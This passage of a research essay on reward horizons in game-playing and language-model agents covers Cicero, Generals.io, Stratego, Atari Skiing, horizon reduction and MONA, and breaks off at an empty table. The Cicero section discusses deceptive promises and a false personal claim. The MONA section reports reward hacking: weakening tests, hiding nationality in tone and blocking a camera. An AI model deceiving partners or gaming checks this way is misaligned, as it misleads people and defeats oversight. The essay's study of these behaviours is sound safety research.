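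These strong results over whole games show that one turn of planning with a game-long estimate is enough to beat most players in such a league. They are weaker evidence about very long alliances. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that five minutes leaves people little time for the detailed negotiations in which they might outdo a program. The fixed end date also removes the later years, when old promises are often tested.

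The orders also suggest that cooperation was not Cicero's main advantage. Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often one player supported another's move and the other player made that move. This happened 2.6 times per game for Cicero and 3.5 times for the human players it was beating in the same games. Talking did help Cicero coordinate, since the figure was only 2.1 when the developers recalculated its orders as they would have been before any conversation.

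### The dispute over betrayal

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people, disputes this. It cites messages from a game in which Cicero played France as evidence of betrayal and of premeditated deception, meaning that Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep. In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. The developers say that Cicero does not plan to break its word, but changes its plan when the position changes.

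The two accounts differ over what Cicero was planning when it made a promise. The deception was premeditated if its planned orders already contradicted the promise, but Cicero changed its plan if those orders matched the promise and the next calculation produced something better. The messages and final orders can look the same in both cases, so a published conversation is rarely enough to decide between them. The order of events can help, because a promise to one player would be hard to explain as a change of plan if Cicero had already agreed with another to attack that player.

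#### How a false promise could arise

Cicero's design makes the developers' account plausible for many broken agreements. Messages about the current turn start from the orders that Cicero intends to give, and Cicero revises those orders throughout the negotiation. Very little holds it to an earlier version. When it chooses its orders, it maximises

expected final score + 0.003 × log(probability under the imitation policy).

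The second term favours orders that fit the conversation. Suppose the imitation policy assigns 100 times as much probability to keeping a promise as to breaking it. Keeping the promise then has an advantage of 0.003 × log(100), or about 0.014. Cicero will break it if one of its candidate attacks raises its estimated final score by more than 1.4 percentage points. The developers chose the small weight of 0.003 so that Cicero would respect the conversation when several options were about equally good.

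The same design can also produce promises that are false from the start. The language model did not always follow its instructions. In a test of 126 situations, two experts on the team judged 93 per cent of its unfiltered messages consistent with the planned orders. In another test, which included only 20 messages that contradicted the plan, the filter caught 65 per cent of them. To answer quickly, Cicero also used a separate machine for its conversation with each player and another to update its orders. A message to England could therefore be slightly out of date about what Cicero had just discussed with Germany.

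Another filter could favour misleading messages without any instruction to lie. For each of eight possible messages, it predicted the recipient's response and estimated how well Cicero's planned orders would then do. If these estimates differed enough, it discarded the three lowest-scoring messages. The filter was meant to stop Cicero from revealing an attack to its victim, so the messages that passed would tend to be those that left the victim unprepared.

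Promises about the distant future fit neither account well. A non-aggression agreement may cover many turns, but Cicero's intent extends only to the next movement turn, and only the part for the current turn is planned. When Cicero agreed to such a pact, it produced the kind of message that people send in that position. It had no plan to keep or break the pact three years later, but the result for Russia was the same as a betrayal.

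#### What the conversations can show

*AI Deception* also reports that Cicero explained to Russia why it had attacked, but the explanation is weak evidence of Cicero's reasons. The planning algorithm had compared estimated scores, and the language model then wrote something that sounded like a player defending an attack. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the language model had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complex set of actions, and they trained one of their filters to catch bad justifications.

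In another example, Cicero returned to a game after an absence, and when a player asked where it had been, its answer implied that it had a girlfriend. *AI Deception* calls this a bald-faced lie and suggests that it may have increased the player's trust. The statement was false, but Cicero's intents contain only orders on the board, so its planning could not have chosen the statement for its strategic value. The language model was known to invent details about a personal life because it had learned from people who chatted about theirs, and the developers had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this.

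*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) offers a more systematic test that helps distinguish deception from a change of plan. It compares the orders a player planned before negotiating, the moves mentioned in the player's messages and the orders the player finally gave. A player who planned to attack, promised peace and attacked was probably deceiving someone, while one who planned peace, promised it and then attacked may have changed plans. The same comparison for the recipient of a message shows whether it persuaded them to make a move they had not planned.

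The study found that Cicero was strong at tactics and weaker at persuasion. This fits the counts of coordinated moves and suggests that skilful manipulation probably does not explain most of Cicero's success. It does not rule out deception, since a player can lie often but persuade few people.

### Alliances that last many turns

In judging strategic reach, how far ahead a deception was planned matters more than whether it was planned at all. A player can decide to attack this turn, promise peace a minute later and attack when the turn ends. That deception is premeditated, but it only requires planning for one turn, which Cicero certainly did. The examples in *AI Deception* would be evidence of long-range strategy if Cicero had kept an ally for years of game time in order to attack at the best moment. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* notes that human betrayers often prepare the position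 for an attack while hiding their aims in carefully worded messages. Cicero might reach the same position because its value function rates it highly, without having chosen the victim in advance.

If the developers' account is right, a long alliance is a series of separate decisions. Cicero keeps supporting its partner because, on each turn, it estimates that cooperating will lead to a higher final score than attacking. The alliance can last for most of the game and help Cicero's final result, although Cicero plans no further than the next half-year. It will also end without warning on the first turn when attacking has the higher estimated score.

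Whether Cicero ends alliances at the right time depends on how well it estimates the harm from losing trust. Its value function takes the board and recent orders as input, but none of the messages. It can learn from the board that a player with exposed borders and an angry neighbour tends to finish badly, but it can't distinguish an attack on someone who never trusted Cicero from an attack that broke a promise made five turns earlier. Bakhtin and colleagues state that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect a relationship over the rest of the game, and suggest that modelling this might let it use dialogue more strategically.

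## Generals.io and Stratego agents rewarded only for winning

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for the online strategy game Generals.io that reached the top of the human rankings. It was trained from random parameters, without human games, and its only rewards were 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaStar's reward for winning was not discounted, but the agent first learned its strategies from human games. OpenAI Five learned without human games, but it also received rewards for gold and towers during play.

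### The price of a castle

In Generals.io, two players fight on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and each tries to capture the other's base, called the general. On each half-second turn, a player may move units from one cell to a neighbouring one. When opposing armies meet, they cancel one for one and the larger keeps the cell. Players see only their own cells and the ones next to them, but a scoreboard lists each side's total land and army.

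The general produces one unit every other turn, and every 50 turns each plain cell a player owns gains a unit. The map also has 9 to 11 neutral castles, each with a garrison of 40 to 50 units. A player who captures a castle loses as many units as the garrison held. The castle then produces units as fast as the general does, so replacing those units takes 80 to 100 turns. Until then, the player's army is smaller than it would have been without the capture, and an opponent who notices the drop on the scoreboard can attack.

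Capturing a castle is therefore a modestly long-range choice. The agent's self-play games averaged about 730 turns, so a castle took roughly an eighth of a game to replace the army used to capture it. Ranked games on the public server are shorter, averaging about 390 turns in a sample of 10,000, so there this takes a fifth to a quarter of the game.

### Learning from the final result

The supplement to the paper gives a discount factor of γ = 1, so a win counts in full however far away it is. As with OpenAI Five, credit for a single move still has to come from the turns soon after it. With λ = 0.9, a change in the value function's estimate 80 turns after a move has only 0.02 per cent of its full weight. The training program also collected play in stretches of 512 turns, which is shorter than an average game.

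A castle takes so long to replace the units used to capture it that the decision to capture it can no longer receive credit directly. So the value function has to learn that players with an extra castle and 40 fewer units tend to win more often, at least when no attack is coming.

But the value function can learn this only from games that somebody wins, and on a full-size map an agent that moves at random almost never finds the enemy general. Straka and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult tasks. At first, they placed the two generals only 2 to 6 steps apart, so that even clumsy play sometimes led to a win. They widened the distance in five stages, until the generals were 17 to 28 steps apart. The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60 per cent of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random.

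The curriculum is a form of human help, although it adds no reward. The designers also gave the network a record of the castles and enemy armies the agent had seen, and the current point in the 50-turn production cycle. The agent therefore started with some human knowledge of the game, even though it had no human games to copy and no reward for progress.

The agent trained only against its own current version, with no league of past players. For games against people, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates. From early in training, this averaged version was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one. They suggest that the averaged version keeps responses to opponents that the latest version no longer faces, which was also part of the purpose of AlphaStar's league.

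### Two months on the public ladder

The agent played on the game's public ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026 and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It came first in all ten weekly standings. It won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as its best player ever. That record includes a few games played after 8 June. The agent also beat another leading player, shimatetsu, 32–18.

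The agent came first under every method Straka and colleagues used to recompute the players' ratings. Its lead was least certain under the method that gave the most weight to recent games, with a 25 per cent chance that another player was rated at least as high. The long series against Mithraaaa is better evidence of the agent's strength because it does not depend on the rating method.

The suspicion that AlphaStar won through faster and more precise control applies less here, because Generals.io allows every player one move per turn. The agent chooses a move in about 32 milliseconds and never runs out of time, but people can queue moves in advance. The agent may still win many games through precise manoeuvres in close fights. Match results don't distinguish these wins from wins through patient investment, so they don't establish how far ahead the agent's strategy reached.

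Straka and colleagues also found a component of the network whose activity seemed to track the hidden enemy general. After the two sides had met but before the general was visible, the component's strongest response fell on or next to the correct 3-by-3 block of cells on 79 per cent of turns, compared with 12 per cent for random guessing. They did not test whether the agent used this information to choose moves, and the information concerns the general's current location, not the agent's later actions.

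### The 2025 agent that only attacked

A year earlier, a reward for winning had not been enough in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025), which trained a network to imitate strong human players and then improved it through self-play. When the final result was the only reward, the agent gathered its army and attacked in almost every game. Straka's account of the project, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, reports that this took it from about 150th place on the ladder into the top 100. Players who could defend well and build a lasting advantage still beat it, and it never captured castles.

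This agent also trained with γ = 1, so discounting did not make it short-sighted. Straka attributes the problem to a local optimum, a strategy that every small change makes worse. An agent's first attempts to use castles would probably lose it games, as would first attempts to use flying units in the StarCraft II example. Straka describes two ways to escape the local optimum, using more computation to explore other strategies or changing the reward, and chose to change the reward because it took less computation.

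Straka and Schmid added potential-based reward shaping, which leaves the best possible policy unchanged. The potential was higher when the agent had more land, units and castles than its opponent, and castles had the largest weight. The shaped agent won 71.9 per cent of its games against the unshaped one, expanded more and sometimes took castles. These captures are weak evidence of foresight because the agent received a bonus as soon as it took a castle, much as OpenAI Five did for towers. In one recorded game, the agent kept capturing castles while under attack.

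The shaping theorem also gives little indication of which policy a limited training run will produce. Agents trained with different weights on land, army and castles played noticeably differently.

| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Imitation of 16,320 human games | Random parameters |
| Intermediate rewards | Land, army and castles | None |
| Opponents in training | Three earlier versions | Its current version |
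| Source of early wins | Skills copied from people | Generals placed close together |
| Training | 36 hours on one H100 chip | Seven days on four H200 chips |
| Place on the ladder | Top 25 | First |

The 2026 agent won 22 of 23 games against its 2025 predecessor and lost the other to a connection failure. It used almost 19 times as many chip-hours, on newer chips, and its simulator ran 78 times as fast on the same processor. The 2025 project also kept most of the network fixed during self-play to save time. Because the agents differed in so many ways, comparing them cannot show how much the lack of intermediate rewards hurt performance.

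### What shaping saved

Straka and colleagues tested this directly in a smaller experiment. They trained four agents on the final result alone and four with shaping added, all on 18-by-18 maps with the same curriculum. All eight had γ = 1, so the experiment compares kinds of reward, not horizons.

The potential this time covered only army and land, so capturing a castle brought an immediate penalty. Suppose each side has 200 units and 60 cells. An agent that uses 40 units to capture a castle loses about 0.14 from the army term and gains about 0.02 from the extra cell. It recovers the difference as the castle produces units. Any advantage from shaping here must therefore have come from something other than a direct reward for capturing castles.

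The shaped agents were slightly behind at first, but after 24 hours they led by about 150 Elo points and won 75 per cent of direct games. After 48 hours, their average lead had fallen to about 90 points and they won 65 per cent. The agents in two of the four pairs were level by then, but in the other two the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 points. The best agent trained on results alone was rated above two of the shaped ones.

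It is hard to tell from only four pairs how quickly the gap closes or whether it always does. The agent that played on the ladder trained on roughly ten times as many turns as the paired agents, and Straka and colleagues expect the advantage of shaping to shrink further at that scale. They did not train a shaped agent for that long, so one might have reached the same level sooner or ended up stronger. OpenAI's win-only experiments in Dota 2 also suggested that intermediate rewards reduce the amount of training needed.

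### Concealment and sacrifice in Stratego

Stratego gives players a different reason to accept an early loss, which is to keep the ranks of their strong pieces hidden. Each side sets up 40 pieces with their ranks hidden from the opponent and tries to capture the enemy flag. When two pieces fight, both reveal their ranks and the weaker one usually leaves the board. A strong piece that wins a fight therefore becomes easier to avoid or trap. An average game takes more than 380 moves, according to Guinness in *Here’s how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*, so a rank revealed early can matter for a long time.

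*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder et al., 2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind agent that learned through self-play without human games and did not search ahead. It won 42 of 50 games against expert players on the website Gravon and ranked among the top three there.

In one of those games, DeepNash gave up two high-ranking pieces early but learned the positions of several of its opponent's strongest ones, while its own stayed hidden. Although it was clearly behind in material, its value function estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and it won. This fits the definition of long-range strategy better than DeepNash's bluffs do. In one bluff, it chased a strong piece with a weak scout as if the scout were its strongest piece, and the opponent lost a spy trying to trap it. The bluff risked little and worked within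 a few moves.

DeepNash may not have been rewarded only for winning. *Stratego Master*, a summary of the research, describes a smaller reward for taking an opponent's piece. If that is right, the early sacrifice is more impressive because it went against the more immediate reward, but DeepNash is a poor example of learning from the final result alone.

*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, the current best agent. *Nature* published it in the 1 October 2026 issue. One network sets up the pieces, another moves them and a third predicts the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos generates several likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces and tests its options against them.

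According to lecture notes by chrisg777 (2025), at least the setup network in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* learned only from the result of the game. This network places the pieces before the first move, so its only reward for a good placement comes at the end of the game, typically hundreds of moves later.

In July 2025, Ataraxos won 15 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, drawing four and losing one. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) reports that the match lasted three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses between games. The agent also won 39 games and lost two against top players at the world championship.

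According to Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026), Ataraxos uses some common bluffs less often than people do. It hides the ranks of its pieces for a long time and keeps pieces that people often sacrifice earlier. Keeping a strong piece hidden means forgoing captures now so that the piece is more dangerous later. It is unclear how much of this behavior comes from training, because Ataraxos also searches before it moves.

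Infobae reports that training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, while the researchers estimate that training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at recent prices. According to Root.cz's *AI poráží nejlepšího hráče hry stratego*, Ataraxos trained on 163 million games and DeepNash on 34 times as many. Ataraxos was both cheaper to train and stronger, but even if DeepNash did earn rewards for captures, this is no evidence against intermediate rewards, because the agents also differ in their learning methods and use of search. The controlled comparison comes from Generals.io, where intermediate rewards saved computation but an agent could reach superhuman play without them.

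## Experiments that lengthen or shorten the reward horizon on purpose

Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1 after one minute or start working toward a reward of 10 that arrives after 20 minutes. The table shows what each option is worth when the agent chooses. In the last column, the agent also earns 1 at minute 2 for preparing the larger reward.

| Half-life | 1 after 1 minute | 10 after 20 minutes | 10 after 20 minutes, plus 1 at minute 2 |
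|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.87 | 0.63 | 1.38 |
| 10 minutes | 0.93 | 2.50 | 3.37 |

With a discount half-life of five minutes, the agent takes the small reward and gives up one ten times as large. The preference reverses at a half-life of about 5.7 minutes, so a modest change in the discount can change which reward the agent chooses. The intermediate reward also reverses the preference, without any change in the discount, and one a third as large would have been enough.

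Timing matters, though. Once the agent has collected the bonus at minute 2, the large reward is still 18 minutes away and worth 0.82. If another chance to earn 1 within a minute came then, the agent would abandon its preparations. If the chance came half a minute later, the agent would keep preparing, because the large reward would be worth 0.88.

The horizon's effect is harder to isolate in real systems. OpenAI Five, for example, won more often with a longer horizon, but it also earned rewards for gold and towers during the game. The Atari game Skiing avoids this problem because it has no intermediate rewards.

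### Choosing a discount for Skiing

In Skiing, the player steers downhill through a series of gates as fast as possible. The only reward comes at the end and depends on the total time, with five seconds added for each missed gate. To learn from a gate missed early, an agent has to connect it with a slightly worse score hundreds of steps later. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) puts the minimum useful discount factor at about 1 − 1/500, or 0.998. With that discount factor, a reward 1,000 steps away is weighted at 14 per cent of its full value, compared with 0.004 per cent at 0.99.

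*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot et al., 2020) presented the first agent to beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari collection. The agent learns 32 policies at once, each with its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999, and its own bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. Before each game, a controller picks one of the policies. Although each policy learns from discounted rewards, the controller favours those that have recently earned the highest undiscounted score over a whole game.

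On Skiing, the controller soon settled on a high discount factor, but Skiing was still the last game in which Agent57 passed the human score. It took 78 billion frames of play, while 51 of the games took at most 5 billion. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute the delay to the high discount factor, which makes returns vary more from episode to episode, so the agent needs more data to tell good decisions from luck.

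They also gave an earlier agent, R2D2, a fixed discount factor of 0.9999. It beat the human score on Skiing, but the setting made training unstable and lowered its performance across the other games. When R2D2 could choose its discount factor for each game, its average score on ten difficult games rose by almost 20 percentage points, on a scale where 100 is the human score and scores are capped at 100. These results are good evidence that no single horizon suits every game.

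The best horizon can also change during training. In Gravitar and several other games, Agent57 began with low discount factors and a strong exploration bonus, then moved to higher discount factors as it improved.

*Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* reports a better Skiing score than Agent57's with less than 0.1 per cent of the computation. The developers do not consider the comparison fair, because they chose a discount factor that suited the game, whereas Agent57 had to find one itself. The two agents also used different learning algorithms. Still, the result suggests that Skiing is not especially hard with a suitable reward horizon.

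### Long tasks that more data did not solve

A high discount factor preserves the weight of a distant reward, but the agent still has to estimate that reward's value accurately from many steps away. Park and colleagues tested whether enough data would solve this problem. They used four simulated robotics tasks: rearranging eight cubes, solving two sizes of a button puzzle and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The agents learned from recorded behaviour and received a signal only for reaching the goal. The largest datasets had a billion steps, 1,000 times the usual size.

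None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and none had any success with the eight cubes. As the datasets grew, performance often stopped improving well below 100 per cent. Using networks up to 35 times larger improved performance on some tasks but did not solve them. The recorded data probably didn't cause these failures, because the same methods solved versions with fewer objects using data collected in the same way.

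The "combination lock" described earlier points to the cause. One learner bootstrapped after every step and the other after every 64 steps. They made similar errors in individual updates, but the one-step learner's values ended up much less accurate, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. In a chain of 4,096 states, value has to pass through 4,096 successive estimates for the one-step learner and only 64 for the 64-step learner.

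Park and colleagues call the remedy "horizon reduction", which means carrying value back from the goal in fewer, longer steps. Unlike lowering the discount factor, this need not make the goal count for less. Adding up several steps of reward before each bootstrap greatly improved results on many of the tasks. On others, including the one with eight cubes, the agent also needed to make decisions at two levels, with one network choosing an intermediate goal and another choosing the actions to reach it.

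"Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable" introduces SHARSA, a method that shortens both the horizon for estimating value and the horizon for choosing actions. SHARSA proposes intermediate goals like those in the recorded data, picks the one with the highest estimated value and imitates recorded behaviour to reach it. It was the only method tested that made real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master all of them.

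A drawback of longer steps is that if the recorded behaviour within a 64-step stretch was poor, the sum of its rewards understates what a better player could have achieved from the same starting point. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that horizon reduction can make the best policy impossible to identify, and describes three ways this happens.

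### When a shorter horizon gives better long-term results

With limited data, an agent can do better over a long horizon by planning for a shorter one. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate from experience where each action leads and then compute the best policy for that estimated model. They generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and judged every policy at a discount factor of 0.99, though the agents could plan with a lower one.

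As the planning discount factor rose, policies performed steadily better on the estimated model, but in the actual problem they improved only up to a point and then got worse. With more data, the best planning discount factor moved closer to 0.99.

The reason is overfitting, where a learner adapts to accidents in its data. At γ = 0, the best policy is simply to take the highest immediate reward in each state, so errors about where actions lead can't affect it. As γ rises, more policies could turn out to be best, depending on where the actions lead. Jiang and colleagues prove that the number of such policies never falls as γ rises and that, except in trivial cases, it eventually reaches at least

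A^(S − 2),

where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. For problems of the size they tested, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With so many candidates and so little data, a poor policy can easily look best by chance.

They also derive an upper limit on how much reward the agent loses through its choice of planning horizon:

loss ≤ R × (γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + 2R / (1 − γ)² × √(log(2SAN/δ) / 2n).

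Here R is the largest possible reward, γₑ is the discount factor used to judge the policy, γ is the one used for planning, N is the number of policies that could be best at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which disappears when γ equals γₑ. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and halves when the agent has four times as much data. The best planning horizon therefore gets longer as data accumulates.

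This may help explain why Agent57 moved to higher discount factors in some games and why OpenAI lengthened OpenAI Five's horizon as it trained. Neither team tested that explanation, and the proof covers agents that plan with an estimated model, which neither agent does.

### Far-sighted behaviour at a discount factor of zero

Even a discount factor of zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, trained agents to care only about their immediate reward in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous action:

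| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. With γ = 0, the next step's reward should not affect training, so the agent should learn to defect. With a standard learning algorithm, it almost always did.

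The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of the best and slightly changes the learners' settings. Each learner still trained with γ = 0, but large populations often learned to cooperate. Cooperation was more common when populations were larger and selection was more frequent.

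Cooperation may appear because the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than the learners optimise for. To test this, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over several steps. Cooperation appeared again, but it disappeared when the loop counted reward from only one step.

Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it selected learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because a learner's current action is evidence of its previous one. A learner that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so it tends to receive a reward of 0, while one that usually defects tends to receive −0.5. Selection therefore favours cooperators even though it is based only on immediate reward.

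The same correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. In three of five runs with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time at γ = 0. It had mostly seen cooperation follow cooperation and defection follow defection, so it attributed the reward from its previous action to its current one.

As a remedy, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the game after every step, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. This "context swapping" brought cooperation close to the level without an outer loop in most settings, but cooperation still reached as much as 20 per cent with ten learners and selection after every step.

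They also simulated a news service in which a recommender tries to predict what users will click. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the selection came back less often. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Context swapping did not work well here. The simulation assumes that recommendations change users, so it is evidence about the training method rather than about real news services.

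In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit of cooperation comes one step later. The experiment therefore shows that selection can produce behaviour the discount factor should have ruled out, but not that it could do so when the benefit is thousands of steps away. Agent57's controller is also an outer loop, and it explicitly selects for the score of a whole game.

### MONA and approval in place of foresight

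In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) shorten the horizon to make training safer. They are concerned about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. Reward hacking is harder to detect when it takes several steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent might first weaken the test that will judge its work and then pass it easily.

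In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the test also reinforces the earlier step that weakened it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, cuts this connection. Each action is trained only on

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing what the action led to. In effect, the discount factor is zero and all the foresight comes from a shaped reward.

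The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In the first two, the agent was a version of Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, each task had two steps, and both methods used the same rewards.

- **Programming.** The agent wrote tests for a problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. Ordinary training produced very simple tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. MONA's agent earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.
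- **Loan applications.** The agent summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the agent described applicants of some nationalities more negatively and used the tone to make its decision. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its accuracy fell sharply. MONA's agent was unaffected.
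- **Camera Dropbox.** In a simple grid world, the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Agents with longer horizons learned to do this, while the agent trained with MONA did not.

The loan task shows that a final reward can teach an agent to pass itself hidden information, but not that monitoring caused the agent to hide it. The agent also received a penalty if a monitor noticed any mention of nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed this penalty and rewarded such mentions, yet the agent still hid nationality in the tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

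The MONA researchers tried a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents experimented with this but went back to normal bidding, as they did under MONA, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

#### What approval must leave out

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the fixed model responded to that signal. Since the approval now reflected the outcome, it rewarded the first half of the hack even though training covered only one step.

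MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, an agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. A short horizon does not rule out every multi-step hack either, since an agent may take the first step for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes the training incentive to set up a multi-step hack.

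#### The cost in performance

The better the approval, the less performance MONA gives up. Perfect approval would be enough to learn the best policy, as with a perfect potential in reward shaping. If the approval comes from an expert's value function, the agent will do at least as well as the expert, assuming that training finds the best action at each step. But an overseer cannot approve of a good move if it fails to see the move's purpose. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced "Move 37", a brilliant move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that initially baffled experts.

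In the programming and loan tasks, MONA agents received less reward in training because they did not use the hack. In the loan task, the agent did about as well as was possible without using nationality. These tasks therefore provide little evidence about how much performance MONA would lose where the best strategy is both legitimate and hard to understand.

Camera Dropbox shows the trade-off more clearly. The researchers calculated approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, then added random errors. As the errors grew, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizons gave good performance without hacking, but a designer would have to find them. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they considered easy enough to detect and correct.

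Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested approval that a model had learned from examples. Heath first confirmed from the original team's released result files that neural-network agents hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA. Heath did not independently replicate this result, but did rerun the original's simpler, table-based method.

For the new experiments, Heath trained one model to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases, compared with 99.9 per cent for the original MONA agent. Heath attributes the poor performance to the agent's short training, which lasted 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. The short training also makes the absence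 of hacking weak evidence that this form of approval prevents it, because an agent that has barely learned to push one box into the hole has had little chance to discover the more complicated trick with two.

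## Language models that play games longer than their training tasks

A general-purpose language model can follow a long-range strategy that it did not learn from rewards. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. That text includes histories, business plans and guides to video games, which describe what people did early in a long project and how it turned out. AlphaStar also learned strategies from people, but only from recorded games, whereas a language model can use anything people have written about a game.

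Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the reward often depends only on whether the model finished a task correctly. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the model attempts a problem several times and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. If an attempt did better than average, training makes every step in it more likely. This version has no discount factor, so the reward horizon is as long as the task.

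It is hard to establish how long commercial models' training tasks are. For example, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game Pokémon Red in May 2026. Readers of *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon*, an account by people who had followed the attempt, could only guess whether Anthropic had trained the model on the game. A game with thousands of decisions may well be longer than any task these models were trained on, but no one can confirm that from the games alone.

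### Diplomacy with a diary and advice

A language model can play a game only through other software, called scaffolding or a harness, which describes the situation to the model, carries out its moves and often stores its notes. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the scaffolding gave each model a text version of the board that included every unit's nearest enemies, nearest supply centres and shortest routes. The scaffolding also listed all legal moves and recent orders, and kept each model's diary. None of the models had special training for Diplomacy.

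Thirteen models each played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The games could run until the game year 1925, about three times as long as Cicero's league games. Larger models generally scored higher on a measure that combined survival, supply centres and early victory. Between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders were invalid.

Other players usually turn against a power as its army grows, but OpenAI's model o3 stayed on good terms with them over whole games, even when it had a large army. This may have lowered its score. In games without negotiation, o3 outscored the Chinese model Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, while in games with negotiation the difference was 0.65 points and could easily have been chance. The researchers suspect that good relationships made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies.

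In a separate test, the researchers changed only the instructions. The models had often ordered their units to hold, perhaps because their training text contained little about Diplomacy strategy. The researchers rewrote the instructions in three stages, and in the final version they told the models that holding never wins and to plan which centres to capture. Hold orders then fell from 59 to 24 per cent of all orders for Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games in ten, up from three. Its parameters had not changed, so the improvement came from the advice people had written into the instructions.

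### Finishing Pokémon

In the Pokémon games, the player explores a large world, trains a team of creatures and defeats a series of gym leaders to earn badges before facing the final opponents. A person needs about 25 hours to finish. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 2025 after several hundred hours. It had significant technical support, according to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*. GPT-5 finished a Pokémon game in 6,470 steps, but projects count steps differently and give their models different tools, so step totals are not comparable.

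Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red are more informative because several versions played with broadly similar scaffolding. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* notes that similar projects usually gave their models much more help. Claude saw the screen with the walkable squares marked, and it kept its own notes. According to *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon*, these are the main places where it got stuck:

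| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
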